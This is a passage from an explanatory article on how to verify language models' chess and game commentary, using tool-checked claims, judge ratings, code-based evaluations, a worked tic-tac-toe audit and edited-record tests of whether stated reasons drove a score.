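| A threat or a forced win | A search of the next moves | Anything beyond the search depth |
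| A win probability | New rollouts under the named policy | Small errors, unless there are many rollouts |
| A win probability | An engine | How weaker players would do |
| The main point of a move | Experts' explanations | Good ideas the experts left out |
| That a reason produced the answer | Experiments that change the text or the record | Other routes to the same answer |

A program can check a threat by letting the threatening side move twice in a row, measuring what that side gains, and then searching for the opponent's best defense. The search can cover every continuation in tic-tac-toe, but in chess it has to stop at a limited depth, so it may miss a slow threat or a late defense.

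Engine values need particular care because an engine assumes far stronger play than most policies are capable of. If White has a forced win that takes 20 exact moves, the engine will put White's chances near 100%, but White might win only half the games between two beginners from that position.

### ACT-Eval: checking one claim at a time

*Hallucinations on the Board* introduced ACT-Eval in August 2026, which combines several of these checks for chess commentary. A language model, GPT-5.4, splits a commentary into claims about the position. Each claim includes the moves needed to reach the position it describes, so ACT-Eval can check it separately. GPT-5.4 then divides each claim into parts and judges them using more than 15 tools. Some tools look up pieces, attacks and legal moves, one plays out a sequence of moves, and others use Stockfish.

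According to one commentary, moving the queen to e4 put it in the center, attacked a bishop on b4, and prepared to enter Black's position along the e-file. The tools confirmed only the first part, since the queen did not attack b4 and a pawn on e5 blocked the file. One false part makes the whole claim false. The judge also checks links between the parts, such as whether one move causes another. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar judge with 18 tools that checks every part separately, so it could miss a false causal link between two true statements.

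ACT-Eval leaves out claims that no tool can settle, such as that a move creates pressure. It is also lenient about threats, because its judge is instructed to accept the claim that a move "threatens" something as long as the threatened move is legal, even if it would gain nothing.

The method also measures how many of the experts' points a commentary covers. The researchers took these points from a chess textbook and from annotated games in the 2026 Candidates tournaments, and human experts reviewed them. Of the 325 test cases, 125 have these points. The other 200 come from 100 positions, each with the engine's best move and a mistake people are likely to make.

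Each model had to explain a given move to a club player. Four models did this both with and without the chess tools. The table gives results without tools, followed by results with them. The last column is an F1 score for spotting bad moves, which combines p, the share of moves called bad that were bad, with r, the share of bad moves that the model caught:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

| Model | False parts | Fully correct claims | Expert points covered | Spotting bad moves (F1) |
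|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% → 9.2% | 53.9% → 59.4% | 44.6% → 44.0% | 12.5 → 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% → 13.4% | 55.3% → 56.4% | 45.3% → 58.3% | 22.2 → 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% → 6.7% | 74.2% → 52.0% | 58.2% → 48.2% | 25.4 → 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% → 14.6% | 40.5% → 54.8% | 30.1% → 53.2% | 23.9 → 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | 24.7% | 16.0% | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | 22.0% | 13.9% | 27.6 |

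Tools made every model's statements more accurate. Gemini's fully correct claims appeared to decline because it used up its tool calls and wrote nothing for 29.8% of the cases, which counted as zero. In the commentaries it did write, about 74% of claims were correct, the same as without tools.

Without tools, the open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggested illegal moves, unlike GPT-5.4 and Claude. With tools, the remaining errors were mainly tactical. The models overlooked defenses or described a sequence as forced when it was not.

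Without tools, GPT-5.4 called 39 moves bad, close to the true number of 41, but only five of those 39 were bad. Picking 39 moves at random would have found about six. With tools, it caught all 41. Stockfish was both one of the tools and the source of the correct answers, so this mostly shows that the model could read an engine's evaluations.

A commentary can also fail by leaving out the main point of a move. In one position, Black checks with the queen on h4. White's king has to go to g1, because the only alternative allows immediate checkmate. Black's rook then captures on g2 with check, uncovering an attack on White's queen. One commentary correctly praised the queen check and made defensible statements about Black's attack, but it never mentioned the rook capture that wins the queen. Checking only for false statements would not reveal this omission.

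No model covered more than 58.3% of the experts' points. Taking the best commentary for each position would raise coverage to 83.1%, so most of the points appeared in at least one model's commentary. A commentary gets no credit for a sound idea that the experts did not mention.

### Agreement with human experts

Four strong amateur players judged 50 of the claims without seeing ACT-Eval's verdicts. Individual players agreed with ACT-Eval on 69% to 83% of the claims, and pairs of players agreed with each other on 73% to 91%. The players agreed with 83% to 94% of ACT-Eval's rejections but only 14% to 57% of its acceptances.

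Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted a player's answer of "mostly correct" as a rejection. The sample also contained only 15 accepted claims. Even so, ACT-Eval is much better at confirming errors than at confirming that a text has none, and the error rates in the table may be too low. The average agreement of 74.5% probably overstates how well ACT-Eval would do on ordinary commentary, because the researchers deliberately chose a sample in which 70% of the claims were rejected.

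ACT-Eval's coverage scores correlated at 0.73 with one player's scores and 0.75 with another's. The two players' scores correlated at 0.84 with each other. ACT-Eval was stricter than the players. On average, it credited commentaries with 33% of the expert points, while the players credited 41% and 47%.

Tools account for much of the judge's success. The researchers selected 29 claims that all four players had confidently marked as false. GPT-5.4 missed 21% of them with tools and 48% without.

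They also compared ACT-Eval with GCC-Eval, an earlier method in which a language model rates a whole commentary from 1 to 5. The model is given engine analysis and a human commentary, but it does not check claims one by one. According to ACT-Eval, at least half the checked parts were false in 451 of 1,948 commentaries. GCC-Eval still rated a third of these at least 4 out of 5 for relevance. It gave such ratings to 96.9% of the commentaries by GPT-5.4 without tools, and to the same share of that model's mostly false ones. GCC-Eval's ratings could be used to tell fluent models from clumsy ones, but not to identify which of a model's commentaries were false.

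A judge can still misread correct evidence. One commentary included the claim that White could not prevent a knight from reaching b4. The tools showed that the knight could still get there after several sampled replies, which supports the claim. GPT-5.4 treated this as evidence against it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same texts, it ranked three models in the same order as GPT-5.4 had, but the error rates differed. Gemini found false parts in 3.2% of its own commentary, whereas GPT-5.4 found them in 7.5%.

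### Separate scores for moves and concepts

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* also gives its judge engine evidence, but asks it to rate an entire explanation. The paper's model, Queen, joins two existing networks: a chess network from the Leela project that plays at a near-superhuman level without search, and SmolLM3, a small language model with 3 billion parameters. Additional layers let the language model use the chess network's internal representation of the board.

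The researchers first trained these layers on questions that a program could answer, about where pieces stood and what they could attack, both on the current board and up to eight moves later. On new questions, the model correctly located pieces 99.97% of the time. It was right about legal moves and attacks 99% of the time on the current board and 96% on future boards.

The model then learned to write explanations from 8,602 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, after Stockfish had removed those that recommended bad moves. It next trained on merged explanations for seven rounds, during which Queen's chess rating rose from 1782 to 2697, with one temporary drop.

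GPT-5.6 Sol also served as the judge. For each explanation, it received Stockfish's three best moves, their scores and continuations, and an automatically generated list of mistakes in the explanation's main line. It gave separate ratings for the moves and variations (structural coherence), for concepts such as forks and pins (conceptual coherence), and for fluency. The researchers also used Stockfish alone to find main lines without a mistake, counting any move that lowers the win rate by at least 10 percentage points as a mistake.

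| Model | Main lines without a mistake | Structural | Conceptual | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 66.6% | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0% | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.5% | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47.1% | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | not measured | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

C1-4B, an earlier chess-trained model, lost all 32 of its test games but wrote almost as fluently as the best models. The three ratings are also more informative separately than averaged. Queen and GPT-5.6 Luna both average 3.57, but Queen scored much higher on variations and lower on fluency.

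The engine evidence helps the judge assess moves more than concepts. The judge receives no list of the forks or pins on the board, so the conceptual rating depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol's own understanding of chess. The paper also reports no comparison with human experts, so its conceptual ratings are weaker evidence than ACT-Eval's confirmed errors.

A simple board check would find some of the conceptual errors. One of Queen's printed explanations includes the claim that a black knight on f8 is "still on its starting square", but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. Queen's training on board questions evidently didn't prevent this kind of mistake in a longer text.

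The researchers also checked whether Queen might be copying the chess network's preferred move and then inventing reasons for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, Queen chose a different move from the network 53.8% of the time. Queen wasn't simply copying in those cases, but it could still have chosen its move before writing the explanation.

### An evaluation written as a program

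A language model can avoid much of this difficulty by writing its evaluation as a program that takes a position and returns a number. *Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for the Game of Pure Strategy, in which two players bid cards from their hands for prizes. One printed program adds the cards left in each player's hand to that player's score. A reader can see that this is wrong, because cards in hand are bids, not points already won. The program also returns a variable that it never defines. The printed code may be abridged, but running it would reveal such an error at once.

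The code shows accurately how the program produced its score, since nothing else contributed to the score. Comments and variable names can still be misleading, and readers can't tell from the code why the language model wrote it that way. But a tester can run the program on thousands of positions, or swap the two players and check that their scores swap too.

Light and colleagues tested their programs by having them guide a tree search in games against one another. They picked the positions where the search's estimate differed most from the final result and showed these to the language model, along with the program's intermediate calculations. The model suggested improvements and rewrote the code. Selecting positions this way makes errors easy to find, but in some of these positions the estimate will have been sound and the player unlucky. If the model rewrites the code to fit those results,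 it could make a good program worse.

Feedback from these games worked better than criticism from another language model. In the card game, programs improved through play beat their opponents by an average of 0.87 points, while those improved through criticism lost by 0.27. The results varied so much that this difference is uncertain. A second test used written guides for conversation in Avalon, a game of hidden roles. Guides improved through play had a win rate of 88%, compared with 37% for those improved through criticism. These experiments used GPT-3.5, so they don't measure how well current models write such programs.

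In *Merge and Conquer* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote programs to evaluate boards in the number puzzle 2048. Early versions improved and then quickly got worse, so every five rounds the system went back to a recent version, usually a high-scoring one. The researchers tested each version in only ten games, so the version it chose may have scored well by luck.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) extends the idea to the rules. A language model writes the game as Python code and revises it until it passes a set of tests. The tests can catch an illegal move or a wrong result before anyone uses the code for rollouts, but only if one of them covers that case.

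*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested search programs with evaluation rules written by language models. The programs scored 32% to 41% against a strong Othello engine, but at most 7% against Stockfish in chess and about 1% against a leading checkers engine. Like other playing results, these scores don't show whether the programs evaluated positions accurately.

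### A complete audit

The following example is invented. It is X's turn on this board:

```
X | O | 3
4 | X | 6
7 | 8 | O
```

A model sees five games that two random players played from this position. It has to describe them and estimate the average return for X under further random play. Replaying the moves gives these results:

| Game | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X4, O3, X6 | X wins on 4-5-6 |
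| 2 | X3, O7, X4, O8 | O wins on 7-8-9 |
| 3 | X8, O6, X3, O4, X7 | X wins on 3-5-7 |
| 4 | X6, O3, X7, O8, X4 | X wins on 4-5-6 and 1-4-7 |
| 5 | X7, O8, X4 | X wins on 1-4-7 |

The model writes: "X won four of the five games. O's only win was along the bottom row. In game 3, X completed the diagonal by playing 3. X should play 4, which threatens both 6 and 7. O cannot win from here. X wins 80% of the time. Final score: 0.8."

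Next, we mark each claim.

| Claim | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| X won four of the five games. | Record | True |
| O's only win was along the bottom row. | Record | True, in game 2 |
| X completed the diagonal in game 3 by playing 3. | Record | False. X completed it with 7. |
| Playing 4 threatens both 6 and 7. | Rules | True |
| O cannot win from here. | Rules and record | False under random play. O can still complete 7-8-9 or 3-6-9. |
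| X wins 80% of the time. | New rollouts | Too high |
| The final score is 0.8. | New rollouts | Too high |

The average return in the five games is (4 - 1)/5 = 0.6, so the score is 0.2 above the average. This gap doesn't by itself make the score a bad estimate, because the average of five games from this position typically differs from the true value by about 0.3.

Suppose 400 more random games give 230 wins for X, 117 draws and 53 losses. The average return is then (230 - 53)/400, or about 0.44, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.37 to 0.51. The model's score is far outside this interval.

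This position has only five free squares, so we can confirm the estimate exactly. Random players could fill the squares in 120 orders. If we stop each game at the first completed line, X wins 68, O wins 16, and 36 are draws. Under random play, X wins 56.7% of the time, and the position's value is (68 - 16)/120, or about 0.43.

The audit gives three results:

- **Agreement with the record:** two of the three statements about the games are true.
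- **Accuracy:** the score is about 0.37 too high for random play, and the win probability is about 23 percentage points too high.
- **Internal consistency:** the evaluation contradicts itself. It reports a win for O and then says that O cannot win from the same position.

The contradiction may also explain the score. If X wins 80% of games and O wins the rest, the average return is 0.6. The average is 0.8 only if the other 20% are draws, which would fit the false claim that O cannot win. The recommended move does fit the analysis, since O can't block both threats.

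The score would instead be too low if it were measured against best play, because X can force a win by playing 4, so the position's value is 1. The claim that O cannot win would also be true if X played perfectly.

### Changing only the outcome

The audit can't show whether the model used the games to reach its score. The model might have based the score on the board alone, or copied 0.8 from an example in its instructions. An edited-record test can separate these possibilities by changing only the outcome shown.

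The simplest version of the test shows the model a position and the results of several games, but not their moves. A second version reverses the results. If the moves are shown, the tester also has to change the ending of each game to match the reversed result. Otherwise the record would contradict itself, and a model might reasonably rely on the moves instead of the result.

Feng and colleagues' tic-tac-toe example would suit this test well, because their instructions told the model to rely only on the playing history. After O took square 3, X played 4 and O won with 7. The tester could change the ending so that X plays 7, O plays 4, and X wins with 9. The return for O would fall from 1 to -1. The strength of the model's response is then

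response = change in the average score / change in the average return

If the model's average score fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the response would be (0.1 - 0.9)/(-1 - 1) = 0.4. The response would be 1 if the model's score always equaled the return, and 0 if the score didn't depend on the return.

The ideal response depends on what the model is asked. A model asked to summarize the games should base its answer entirely on them, while one asked for a position's value under random play should change its score only slightly after a few surprising results. In either case, its statements about who won should match the edited record.

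If the words change but the score stays the same, the score probably came from something other than the results. If the score changes but the words still describe the original result, the text leaves out something that affected the score. Even if both change, the model may have used the result but not the reasons it wrote down. Deleting parts of the analysis, as in the four-in-a-row experiments, tests that separately.

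Each version also needs repeated trials, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) replayed hidden-role games from saved points after rewriting what one player said. It also replayed them from the same points without any rewriting, to measure how much the model's behavior varied on its own.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly tests explanations of models' behavior by changing the prompt. It treats a predicted effect as real if the behavior's frequency changes by at least 50 percentage points, and as absent if it changes by 15 points or less. The gap between these limits reduces the risk of mistaking random variation for an effect.

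No published study appears to have applied an edited-record test to language models' written evaluations of games. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They showed models their earlier attempts at programming problems and at tasks in a text-based science game, along with a reward for each attempt. They kept the attempts but reversed the rewards, replaced them with random values, or removed them.

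The models improved almost as much with false rewards as with true ones. In another test, with a fixed set of attempts, true rewards led to better results than both reversed and random ones in only 14 of 360 combinations of problem and model. Ties did not count as better results, so this figure may be somewhat too low. The rewards still had some effect on what the models did. One model repeated its best earlier program 3.0% of the time with the true reward and 1.6% of the time with the reversed one.

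The models were writing new programs and were not asked to describe the old ones. A model could report a false reward accurately and still make little use of it in its next attempt. Earlier studies also found larger effects. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), reversing or removing the rewards eliminated nearly all the improvement on tasks with known correct answers. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) also reports worse performance without rewards. The effect evidently depends on the task and the model, so these results don't show how a game evaluation would respond.

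*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a later step, in which a model uses a written summary of past experience. The models usually did much worse when the researchers replaced detailed records of earlier attempts with irrelevant ones, but changing written summaries had little effect. In one system that provided only summaries, removing them lowered the success rate, but replacing their text with meaningless symbols made little difference.

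The same could happen when one model writes evaluations and another uses them to choose a move, as in Feng and colleagues' system. A tester should therefore edit the evaluations as well as the game record and see whether the chosen move changes.
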